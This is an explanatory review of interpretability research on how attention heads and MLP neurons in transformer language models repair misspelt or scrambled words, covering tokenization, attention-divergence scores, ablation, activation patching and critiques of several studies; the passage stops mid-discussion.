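# Do the attention heads that track context also repair corrupted tokens? How heads and MLP neurons share the work

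## How a damaged word enters a language model, and what counts as repairing it

Large language models usually give the same answer to a question even when the user misspells a word or scrambles its letters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have begun to ask which parts of a model make this possible. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of components. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, while MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, and called "feed-forward" or FFN layers in many papers) process each place separately. How heads and MLP layers share the work of handling a damaged word is an open question, and the direct evidence comes from a handful of studies since 2024.

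*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can supply a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". All ten models in the study still answer most such questions correctly when the definition contains a stray letter, as in "a youneg swan".

### Tokens and the residual stream

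Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these tokens rather than letters. The usual method keeps frequent words whole and breaks up rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The word "young" is common enough to have its own token, but the misspelling "youneg" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "you" and "neg".

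Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings of a pronoun and a fragment unrelated to age have now replaced the embedding of "young". A human reader can see that "youneg" resembles "young", but the model's input contains very little of that resemblance. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied scrambled words in three Llama models. It found that, at the input, the vector for a scrambled word's last piece bears no relation to the vector of the original word, whether the scrambling is light or heavy, so any likeness has to emerge inside the model.

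From the embedding onwards, every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ performs two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

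The attention heads add their outputs first, and the MLP layer then adds its own. The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. No step erases the embedding of "neg", so if the vector at that position comes to represent "young", later additions have outweighed or cancelled that embedding.

### What heads and neurons can each do

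An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $t$, it compares $q_t$ with the key at each available position $t'$ and gives that position a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at $t$. At "neg", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "you" and so copy information from the start of the word to its end.

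*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head in models of this type can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The stream at "neg" can therefore take in "you", "a" and the wording of the question, but not "swan", which comes later. The model can combine "swan", the most telling context in the definition, with the damaged word only at "swan" itself or at the last position before the answer. So context could well help a model reach "cygnet" without ever making "neg" mean "young".

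An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In its classic form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, in the original transformer one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is one MLP neuron. A neuron becomes active when the stream at its position contains a certain pattern, and it then adds a fixed vector to that stream, in proportion to its activity. Llama 3 uses a gated variant of the formula, but there too a neuron has no input from other positions. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, as *Sightline* (2026) notes.

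This makes it plausible that attention heads and MLP neurons divide the work. A neuron at "neg" has no access to "you" until a head copies it there. The head mostly copies and blends, and the nonlinear step that could turn "you, then neg" into "young" happens in the MLP layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the mixture to "Prize". Kaplan and colleagues describe something similar in a real model for words split into several pieces, where attention gathers the pieces in the first few layers and the MLP layers supply the word.

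Still, the architecture permits this arrangement but does not prove it, because heads can also transform what they carry. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers, and these could often continue an arithmetic sequence correctly when some of its numbers were missing or wrong. Number sequences are very different from misspelt English, but the result shows that some kinds of repair don't require an MLP layer.

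### Local and global context

Tsuji and colleagues define local context as the relationship between tokens split from the same word, and count every other relationship as global context. The link between "you" and "neg" is local, while the link between "neg" and "swan" is global. The link between "you" and "a" is also global, even though the two tokens are neighbours, because they come from different words. An intact "young" is a single token, so it has no local context until a typo splits it.

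Without the definition, "attention heads repair the word" is ambiguous. A head that joins "you" to "neg" and a head that connects either token with "swan" both move information between positions, but they would do quite different jobs.

### Reconstruction and bypass

"Repair" can also mean two things. In reconstruction, the stream at the damaged word (in practice at its last token, "neg") comes to represent "young", and later layers can use it as they would use the real word. In bypass, the model gets the right answer from the undamaged tokens without reconstructing the damaged word. Bypass is hard in the swan example, because an unqualified swan is not a cygnet. It is easier for a definition such as "people of Irelandq or of Irish extraction", from the data of Tsuji and colleagues, where the answer, "Irish", appears undamaged in the definition.

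A correct answer fits either story. Garg and Beck make the point in general terms: matching outputs do not show whether the computation behind them survived the damage. Tsuji and colleagues concede it for their own experiments, where a model might solve the task by ignoring the typo. Wrong answers are not much more informative. Given "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", one of their models, Gemma 2 9B, answered "porridge" instead of "gruel". That counts as a failure, yet the model wrote out the damaged word in its correct spelling, which looks a lot like successful reconstruction followed by a mistake of another sort. (The oatmeal may have helped.)

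Telling the two apart requires looking at the model's internal states. Kaplan and colleagues used a version of the logit lens that finds the vocabulary entry whose embedding is closest to the vector at a word's last token. They took words that normally form a single token and swapped, deleted or inserted a letter. In Llama2-7B, the closest entry was the intended word in about 40% of cases at the best point, around layer 15. So the model does reconstruct some words, but how often is harder to say, because the word might be present in a form that the lens misses, and the experiment did not require the model to use the word afterwards.

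Wang and colleagues instead use a graded measure, the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) between the vector of the intact word and the vector at the last token of its scrambled version, computed at each layer. This too measures only reconstruction, so a model that relied entirely on bypass would score low even if it answered perfectly.

### The word-identification test

Most of the evidence on heads and neurons under typos comes from one set of experiments. Tsuji and colleagues extracted 62,643 word-definition pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They wanted a task that depends on vocabulary and needs little reasoning, so that differences in difficulty would not obscure the effect of the typos. For each model, they ranked the pairs by the likelihood the model assigned to the correct word and kept the top 5,000, or the top 1,000 for the Llama models because the smallest of them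 performed too poorly to yield more. By design, each model gives the correct word for every definition in its own set when the definition has no typos.

To add typos, they ranked the tokens of each definition by importance, using gradients to estimate how strongly the prediction of the right word depends on each token. They then inserted one random letter or digit into each of the $t$ most important tokens. They tested accuracy for values of $t$ from 1 to 16, but analyzed heads and neurons only for 1 and 16. Because the typos are in the most important tokens, bypass should be harder than with randomly placed typos, though the "Irelandq" item shows that it is still possible.

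Every definition exists in three versions. The clean version has the tokens "a / young / swan" and the typo version "a / you / neg / swan". The split version is the control. It keeps the correct spelling but cuts it into as many tokens as the typo version has, for example "a / y / oung / swan". Without it, a comparison of typo and clean inputs could not separate the effect of the wrong letter from that of the extra token. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that models can recover a correctly spelled word from its pieces. When they cut ordinary single-token words into arbitrary pieces, Llama2-7B represented more than 80% of them as the original word by layer 15. A component that only helps to join pieces would also react to "y / oung", so the control helps filter it out. The filter is imperfect because "y" and "oung" at least contain the right letters in the right order, whereas "you"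 is a misleading word in its own right.

The ten models come from three families released in 2024 with openly available weights: Gemma 2 from Google, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese developer Qwen. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Word pairs | Accuracy with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 0.93 |
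| Gemma 2 27B | 5,000 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5,000 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,000 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,000 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,000 | 0.96 |

Larger models lose less accuracy, which agrees with earlier work, but gaps of a point or two deserve little weight because Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, tested each model on its own set of words, and used only insertion typos. They also chose the words each model was most confident about before the typos were added, so accuracy would presumably fall further on other words.

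The team compared the three versions to find "typo neurons", which are more active on typo inputs than on clean or split ones, and "typo heads", whose attention becomes more concentrated or more spread out when there is a typo. A component that reacts to a typo might be repairing it or might just be disrupted by it. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they need to intervene on the component.

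### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what the model can no longer do. If accuracy on "a youneg swan" drops when a certain head is off, the head was in some sense necessary. The result also depends on how the component is switched off. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. Tsuji and colleagues did this with neurons, but for heads they set the attention scores to zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, warns that zeroing can introduce disruptions that never occur in the working model, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to typos. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives the same warning for networks trained without randomly dropping layers. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its output on some other input. Both remove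 the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. With any of these methods, a small drop does not show that the component contributed little, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

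Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced in a different run. To study the typo, one would save the model's internal states from a run on the clean definition, then run it on the damaged definition, overwrite one state with its clean counterpart, and see whether the probability of "cygnet" recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising patches states from the damaged run into the clean one and shows which states are necessary for the answer. The choice of direction can change which components appear to matter. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output does not help while the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. A researcher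 who ran only the denoising experiment could therefore miss that the circuit needs the head. Typos also make patching position by position harder, because it needs sequences that line up, and "young" occupies one position while "youneg" occupies two. The split version has the right length and could serve as the clean run.

### Four answers

Published work offers four answers to what repairs a damaged word. Tsuji and colleagues argue that attention heads repair typos by drawing on the context broadly rather than on particular tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the repair to heads that specialise in the damaged word's own pieces, and find that the rest of the sentence adds very little. A third answer places the core of the repair in MLP neurons, based on the typo neurons reported by Tsuji and colleagues and on evidence from Kaplan and colleagues that MLP layers supply the word once its pieces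 have been combined. Garg and Beck conclude that repair depends on what accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, not on any single specialised head.

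## The view that heads repair words by reading the wider context

Tsuji and colleagues claim that heads repair typos by using the surrounding sentence. They had reason to expect this because earlier models built only for spelling correction did better when they were given longer stretches of text. A language model might likewise use the sentence to infer the intended word. They considered two kinds of head that could help, one that focuses on a few important tokens and one that spreads its attention over the context. They concluded that models fix typos with the second kind.

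### Measuring how widely a head attends

Because a head's attention weights at each token sum to one, they form a probability distribution. The weights at the $m$-th token, one for each token up to and including it, make up the $m$-th row of the head's attention map. Tsuji and colleagues compare each row $P$ with the uniform distribution $U_m$, which gives all $m$ tokens the same weight, $1/m$. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

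$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{1/m} = \log_2 m - H(P)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the row, which grows as the head spreads its weights more evenly. The divergence is zero when all the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 m$, when one token gets all the weight. That maximum grows with the length of the row, and typos make prompts longer, so the team divides each divergence by $\log_2 m$ to get a value between 0 and 1.

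For a row of four weights, $\log_2 m$ is 2. If the head puts 0.7 on one token and 0.1 on each of the others, the entropy is about 1.36 bits and the divergence is 0.64, so the value is 0.32. If the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.92 bits and the value falls to 0.04.

To score head $h$ on a dataset $X$, the team adds up these values over all the rows of a prompt and averages the sums over the prompts:

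$$s_h^{X} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{m}\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x,m,h}\,\|\,U_m)}{\log_2 m}$$

(The row for the very first token has to drop out, because the formula would divide zero by zero.) They compute the score on the typo, clean and split versions of the definitions, then subtract the larger of the two control scores from the typo score:

$$\Delta_h = s_h^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_h^{\text{clean}},\, s_h^{\text{split}}\right)$$

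Suppose the row above has the value 0.32 on both controls and 0.04 on the typo version, and nothing else changes. Then $\Delta_h$ is −0.28. A head that sharpened its attention by the same amount would score +0.28. Tsuji and colleagues interpret a large positive score as a sign that a head fixes typos by focusing on specific tokens, and a large negative score as a sign that it fixes them by attending widely. Their "typo heads" are the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores in either direction, or three heads in Gemma 2 2B, ten in the 9B model and 22 in the 27B model.

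### The scores in ten models

The table gives the average of $\Delta_h$ over all the heads of each model, with the standard deviation (SD) between heads.

| Model | Average, 1 typo | SD, 1 typo | Average, 16 typos | SD, 16 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.0045 | 0.0038 | −0.0295 | 0.0317 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.0042 | 0.0041 | −0.0276 | 0.0335 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.0032 | 0.0049 | −0.0221 | 0.0394 |
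| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.0040 | 0.0045 | −0.0330 | 0.0442 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.0039 | 0.0040 | −0.0295 | 0.0383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.0049 | 0.0044 | −0.0368 | 0.0398 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.0043 | 0.0046 | −0.0347 | 0.0557 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.0053 | 0.0056 | −0.0401 | 0.0434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.0047 | 0.0052 | −0.0343 | 0.0420 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.0050 | 0.0057 | −0.0369 | 0.0452 |

With one typo, every average score is negative, between −0.0032 and −0.0053. In all ten models, the most negative score is about ten times the size of the largest positive one, so almost all the typo heads are heads whose attention spreads out. Larger models have a higher proportion of heads with scores near zero, so their responsive heads stand out more.

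With 16 typos, the averages move further in the same direction, to between −0.022 and −0.040, roughly seven or eight times the shift for a single typo. The same heads respond in both cases. Tsuji and colleagues checked this with a ranking measure used to evaluate search engines. It equals 1 when the order of heads found with one typo is also the best possible order for the scores with 16, and it was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every model.

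This is reasonably good evidence for the view. The effect has the same direction in models from three developers and at every size from 1B to 32B, grows with the damage, and involves a stable set of heads. The split control also makes it unlikely that the extra tokens alone explain the effect. If heads helped mainly by focusing on a few tokens, some should have large positive scores, but hardly any do.

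The shifts are very small, though. In the worked example, a clear change in one row moved the score by 0.28. One typo moves the average head's score, summed over the whole prompt, by between a fiftieth and a ninetieth of that. Most heads therefore attend almost exactly as they did before, and the argument depends on the few at the negative end.

### Three heads reading "pbrocessed"

Tsuji and colleagues plotted the attention maps of typo heads in Gemma 2 9B and described three heads. In their example, the definition was "not refined or processed", the answer was "unrefined", and the typo turned "processed" into "pbrocessed".

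Their best example is head 7 in layer 5, which responds to connections in meaning. They say that it fixes the typo by using synonyms. The obvious candidate for a synonym in this definition is "refined", which comes before "processed", so a head can carry information from it to the damaged word. They regard this as a typical case of repair from global context.

Head 11 in layer 2 picks out sentence boundaries, which have no obvious connection with a misspelt "processed". In the published paper, Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the head may detect typos as well as boundaries, or that typos may simply damage it. Their earlier preprint, which has the same attention map, stated outright that typos damage this head and that it doesn't help to fix them.

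The role of head 3 in layer 30 is less clear. The team first describes it as fixing typos through local context, meaning the pieces of the word. They then redrew the maps, correcting for how much information the head carries from each token. In the corrected map, the head links distant parts of the prompt, such as the "A" before the answer and the "Q" before the question. It also attends to unusual splits in both the split input and the typo input, so it responds at least partly to the fragments rather than the misspelling.

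Of the three heads, only the one in layer 5 clearly fits the general conclusion, and it fits only half of it. A head that finds synonyms uses the wider context, but it seems to do so by picking out particular tokens, which Tsuji and colleagues say typo heads don't do. The only evidence that this head repairs anything is its attention map, and nobody has shown that the vector at "pbrocessed" would move away from "processed" without it.

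### Related evidence from translation models

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) addresses that missing step in a different kind of model. It examines four translation systems: OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB. Each has an encoder, a stack of layers that reads the source sentence and whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The team took sentences from European Parliament debates and, where possible, inserted one grammatical error into each: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun switched between singular and plural.

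They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure for sets of vectors, to measure how far the encoder's vectors for the wrong words were from its vectors for the correct words at each layer. Then they masked one head at a time and measured the distance again to identify what they call Robustness Heads, which push the wrong word's vector towards that of the correct word. A head therefore qualifies as a Robustness Head by its effect on repair, or more precisely reconstruction, while a typo head only has to change its attention.

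The Robustness Heads attend to words that would help a person choose the right form. When an English article is wrong, they attend mostly to adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, and the word after the article decides between "a" and "an". In French, where most adjectives follow the noun, they attend mainly to nouns. For prepositions, they attend to verbs, nouns and determiners. After the encoders were trained further on sentences with errors, the vectors of wrong words were very close to those of the correct words in most cases, and the errors reduced translation quality much less. For NLLB, wrong articles lowered the score on the COMET quality scale by 0.74 points before this training and by 0.01 after it.

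This is good evidence that attention heads can repair a word by using its context, but it doesn't carry over easily to typos. A wrong article is correctly spelt, so only the context can show which article the writer meant, whereas "youneg" still contains every letter of "young". In Llama or Gemma, attention also cannot reach ahead from an article to the next word. Issam and colleagues only hypothesise that models of this type behave in a similar way, especially in their early layers. They also note that before the extra training, the wrong and right words may grow more similar partly because they share the same sentence, which would happen without any repair. The heads they describe attend selectively, so the study supports repair from context but not the idea that wide attention produces it.

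### Spreading attention as a symptom

Tsuji and colleagues concede that a head that reacts to a typo may only be disturbed by it. Such a disturbance could produce a negative score. For example, a head might normally attend from "swan" to an adjective, putting most of its weight on "young". If the typo leaves no recognisable adjective, the head may spread its weight over the whole phrase, which would make its score negative.

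*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) also computes the KL divergence of every head's attention from uniform, in this case to detect when models produce false statements. It similarly treats near-uniform attention as a sign that the model is uncertain which token to attend to. Van Dijk trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether a model's answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and question set. One of the three models was an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, which Tsuji and colleagues also studied.

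The hallucination study doesn't settle how to interpret typo heads. It includes no typos, and it measures attention while the model writes its answer, whereas Tsuji and colleagues measure attention over the prompt. The link between the spread of attention and error isn't simple either, since van Dijk also expects false answers when a head concentrates on misleading tokens. But the study does show that a fall in KL divergence can plausibly be interpreted as something close to the opposite of repair.

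The most obvious way to test the two interpretations is to compare cases where the model answers correctly despite a typo with cases where the typo leads to a wrong answer. The typo heads should spread their attention more in the correct cases if wide attention repairs words, and more in the wrong ones if it is a symptom. Tsuji and colleagues made this comparison for neurons, with 100 examples of each kind, but report none for heads. They did switch typo heads off, and the results differed a good deal between models.

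### What the score leaves out

The score also does not depend on which tokens a head attends to, so a row with 0.7 on "you" gets the same value as a row with 0.7 on "Q". This matters more because Tsuji and colleagues report that most typo heads attend strongly to the marker that opens every prompt. The marker is always the same, so it carries no information about the definition, and weight on it is often a sign that a head is idle.

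Suppose a head at "neg" starts with 0.7 of its weight on the marker and 0.1 on each of three other tokens. It then becomes active and moves 0.3 from the marker to "you", so the weights are now 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The value of the row falls from 0.32 to 0.14. Under the score's definitions, the head has started to attend widely, although it has actually started to focus on one specific token, which is part of the damaged word. The correction that the team applied to its plots might catch cases like this, since it removed the attention to the marker in the layer 5 head. The team left the correction out of the score because the corrected weights no longer lie between 0 and 1.

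So a head could have a negative score even if it only joins the pieces of the word and takes nothing from the rest of the sentence. This possibility is worth considering because Wang and colleagues found that removing the context barely affected the reconstruction of scrambled words. *Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a blog post about an informal test on Llama 3.2 1B, likewise attributes most of the correction of words shown without context to a single first-layer head that joins the pieces. Its author suspects that other mechanisms contribute when context is available.

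The score also doesn't show where in the prompt the change happens. For neurons, Tsuji and colleagues looked only at the damaged words and the position just before the answer, but for heads they added up every row. If attention spreads at "neg", the model may be gathering information to reconstruct "young". If it spreads at the last position before the answer, this may reflect a search for another route to "cygnet", which would be bypass, or uncertainty about the answer. All three lower the total in the same way.

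### A tilt towards negative scores

The subtraction has a further problem, which Tsuji and colleagues don't discuss. Because they subtract the larger of two controls, $\Delta_h$ tends to come out negative even if typos have no effect. This is an argument from their formula rather than a measured result.

Suppose a head's true score is 0.50 on the typo, clean and split inputs, and measurement noise turns these into 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 in random order. If the typo input gets 0.51, the larger control is 0.50 and $\Delta_h$ is +0.01. If it gets 0.50 or 0.49, the larger control is 0.51 and $\Delta_h$ is −0.01 or −0.02. The average is about −0.007, and two of the three outcomes are negative, even though the typo doesn't change the head's true score. For independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected $\Delta_h$ is about $-0.56\sigma$.

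An average below zero is therefore weak evidence on its own. But this noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging over a thousand or more prompts should make it small. It would also produce positive and negative extremes of roughly similar size, whereas the actual extremes differ by a factor of ten.

The tilt also requires the clean and split scores to be close, which they may not be. As printed, the formula sums over rows, and a split prompt has more rows than a clean one. Each extra row can add as much as 1 to the total, roughly 200 to 300 times the average shift with one typo. If the extra rows nearly always make the split score the larger control, the tilt almost disappears, and $\Delta_h$ becomes a comparison between typo and split inputs.

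In that case, a negative score would show only that a head attends less sharply to a prompt with "you / neg" than to one with "y / oung". A head that joins pieces could produce this by attending sharply to "y" when it reaches "oung" and less sharply to "you" when it reaches "neg", without reading any more of the sentence than usual. The paper gives the differences but not the three scores behind them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

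### Do context-tracking heads do the repairing?

Even if typo heads do repair words, they may not be the heads that track context in ordinary text. Tsuji and colleagues selected them because their attention changes when a typo appears. A head that links related words in the same way whether or not one is misspelt would score close to zero and would not be selected, yet it might supply the information the model needs. This is especially likely for bypass, where the model can rely on heads that carry the undamaged tokens as they always do.

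A direct test would first identify heads that bring related words together in clean text, then measure whether the same heads help when a word is damaged. For example, researchers could patch the heads' outputs from the split version into the typo version and check whether the answer recovers. Testing the heads one at a time might still miss their role. When Garg and Beck switched off all eight heads in a single layer of a small model, accuracy on corrupted number sequences was almost unchanged on average.

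Two existing findings bear on this question indirectly. The layer 5 head in Gemma 2 9B attends to related words, which looks like ordinary context tracking, though the example covers only one head and one definition. In the translation study, the Robustness Heads attended to much the same parts of speech after training on errors as before, and the encoders relied on these heads more. Issam and colleagues conclude that the training builds on structure the models already had. That fits the idea that a model repairs words with heads it already uses to read context, at least for errors that only context can resolve.

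## The view that heads repair words by joining their pieces, with little help from context

A misspelt word usually keeps most of its letters, so a model may be able to identify it without the rest of the sentence. On this view, attention heads repair the word by gathering its fragments at its last token, much as they do for any word that the tokenizer splits. Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They studied typoglycemia, a popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order, and concluded that language models rely on the form of the word and use very little context.

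### Scrambling the word and removing the sentence

Wang and colleagues started with 20,000 samples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset of Wikipedia passages, and kept the 7,556 that met their conditions. Each target word has at least ten letters and is a single token when spelt correctly, so the team has one intact vector for comparison.

They varied the scramble ratio and the context integrity. The scramble ratio is the share of a word's inner letters that they shuffled; the first and last letters always stayed in place. At a ratio of 0.5, they shuffled five of the ten inner letters of "relationship", turning "onshi" into "niosh" and the word into "relatinioshp". Context integrity is the share of the surrounding words that they kept. They replaced the others with underscores, because deleting them would have changed the length and syntax of the sentence. In their example, a context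 integrity of 0.5 replaces "good" and "dictator" in "its good relatinioshp with the dictator". At 0, only underscores surround the word. They tested five levels of each variable, for 25 combinations.

The main analysis covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. The published paper adds Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, 1.5B and 32B, with similar results.

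The team calls its cosine measure of reconstruction the Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore. At layer $L$ it is

$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(L)} = \frac{x_o^{(L)} \cdot x_s^{(L)}}{\lVert x_o^{(L)}\rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(L)}\rVert}$$

Here $x_o^{(L)}$ belongs to the original word and $x_s^{(L)}$ to the last token of the scrambled one. They compared pairs of scrambled versions of the same word to check that the score reflects the model's behaviour. In each pair, they tested whether the version with the lower final-layer score also caused a larger shift in the model's predictions for the following text, relative to the intact word. This held for nearly every pair in which the two versions differed greatly in how scrambled they were.

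That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because heavier scrambling could lower the score and disturb the predictions for separate reasons. Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide better evidence in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, using an almost identical measure. They split correctly spelt words into two tokens and ranked the splits by how close the final vector came to that of the intact word. In the closest fifth, Llama 2 7B's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the most distant fifth.

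### Word form against context

SemRecScore rises with depth, but it rises less for words that are more heavily scrambled. At a scramble ratio of 0.25, words reach what Wang and colleagues call near-perfect reconstruction by the final layer. Fully scrambled words reach only 0.5, which they describe as lagging by 30%. These figures don't quite fit together, because a 30% gap would put the lightly scrambled words at only about 0.7 or 0.8. In the 70B model, the score of heavily scrambled words falls in the later layers. The team suggests that a larger model ends up treating such strings as unrelated to the original word.

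Removing context changed very little. At any scramble ratio, the curves for the five levels of context almost coincide, even for fully scrambled words, where context should be most useful. The only visible difference they report is a slight drop for lightly scrambled words when no context is left. Issam and colleagues worried that in their translation models, a wrong and a right word might grow similar just because they share a sentence. If that explained the similarity here, removing the sentence should have lowered the score much more.

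Some behavioural evidence also supports this view. In *Close or Cloze*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) tested whether models can recover words that an attacker has altered. For the open models in their study, recovery without context correlates with recovery in context. We would expect this if both depend on reading the form of the word, but a better model would probably do better at both anyway.

However, the finding that context helps little covers only longer words, which readers can usually identify from the remaining letters. Hardly any twelve-letter English word other than "relationship", for example, begins with "relati" and ends in "p". A reader does need the rest of the sentence to see that "form" should be "from", but the study excludes words that short.

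The team also removed some context that the models couldn't have used. At "relatinioshp", attention can reach "good" but not "dictator", so hiding "dictator" could not have changed the score. SemRecScore also doesn't detect bypass, so a model may still use the rest of the sentence later to answer a question.

### Heads that attend to the word's own pieces

To find out how models use the form of a word, Wang and colleagues measured how much attention its last token pays to the word's own tokens. For each layer they computed

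$$\text{AttentionSelf} = \sum_{h} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(h)}_{n,i}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the word, $h$ runs over the layer's heads, and $a^{(h)}_{n,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$ of the word when it updates the last one. In all three Llama models, this sum grows with the scramble ratio at every layer. In the 3B model it follows much the same pattern when the context is gone, so the team describes it as a fixed process rather than a response to the available context.

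A small number of heads account for much of this attention. In the 1B model, heads 2 and 3 of the lowest layer attend to the word's tokens whenever the word is scrambled. Heads 12 and 26 do so in the middle layers, and heads 14, 24 and 25 do so in the last layer. More heads become active as the scrambling increases, but those already active change little. This pattern is the basis for the claim that models have specialised heads for word form.

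The measure makes the claim look stronger than it is. The sum includes the last token itself, so a head can score highly just by attending from that token to itself. The three heads in the last layer also score highly for intact words, which have only one token here, so at least in that case they aren't joining pieces.

The number of pieces also affects AttentionSelf. A head that gives equal weight to each of 20 tokens gives 0.10 to a word in two pieces and 0.20 to a word in four. Heavier scrambling probably produces more pieces, so AttentionSelf could rise even if no head changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also had no control like the split input of Tsuji and colleagues, so heads 2 and 3 might respond the same way to any split word, misspelt or not.

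The team also compared attention with the MLP layers in the 1B model by computing SemRecScore at six points inside each layer. The output of attention raised the score considerably in the early layers, while the raw output of the MLP layers often lowered it slightly. The team concludes that MLP layers can't merge fragments because these layers process each token separately. But once a head has brought the fragments together, an MLP layer could still turn them into a word. The vector it adds need not resemble the finished word, since it only has to supply what is missing from the stream. A low score for the raw output is therefore poor evidence that MLP layers don't help.

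Wang and colleagues showed where attention goes while a model reconstructs a word, but they did not switch off any of the heads, so their study leaves open whether the reconstruction depends on them.

### Joining pieces in undamaged text

The best evidence that heads join fragments comes from correctly spelt words, and the earliest of it comes from translation models. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained models in which each head learns how narrowly to focus its attention. One head in the first encoder layer learned to combine the pieces of some split words and left most whole words alone.

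Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found heads of this kind in Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. They did not rely on attention weights, which may misrepresent how much a head actually takes from a token. Instead, they split each attention update into separate vectors, one for each head and source token, and measured how much each vector $z_j$ contributes to the resulting sum $y$:

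$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

A vector close to $y$ gets a high score, and a vector no closer to $y$ than the zero vector gets a score of zero. By this measure, some heads in the lower layers move information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. They are among the most important heads in their layers when the model processes a later piece, and unimportant otherwise.

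Ferrando and Voita distinguished these subword merging heads from previous-token heads, which usually draw most of their information from the preceding token, whatever it is. The distinction is less clear for a typo such as "youneg". A previous-token head carries "you" to "neg" in the same way that it carries "a" to "you", although the first transfer is local and the second is global.

Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching to test whether attention causes the joining. They paired splits that end in the same token. For example, Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po / or" but reconstructs "error" badly from "err / or". They ran the model on "err / or" and replaced one layer's attention output at "or" with the output from the "po / or" run. If that output carries the first fragment, the vector at "or" should end up closer to "poor".

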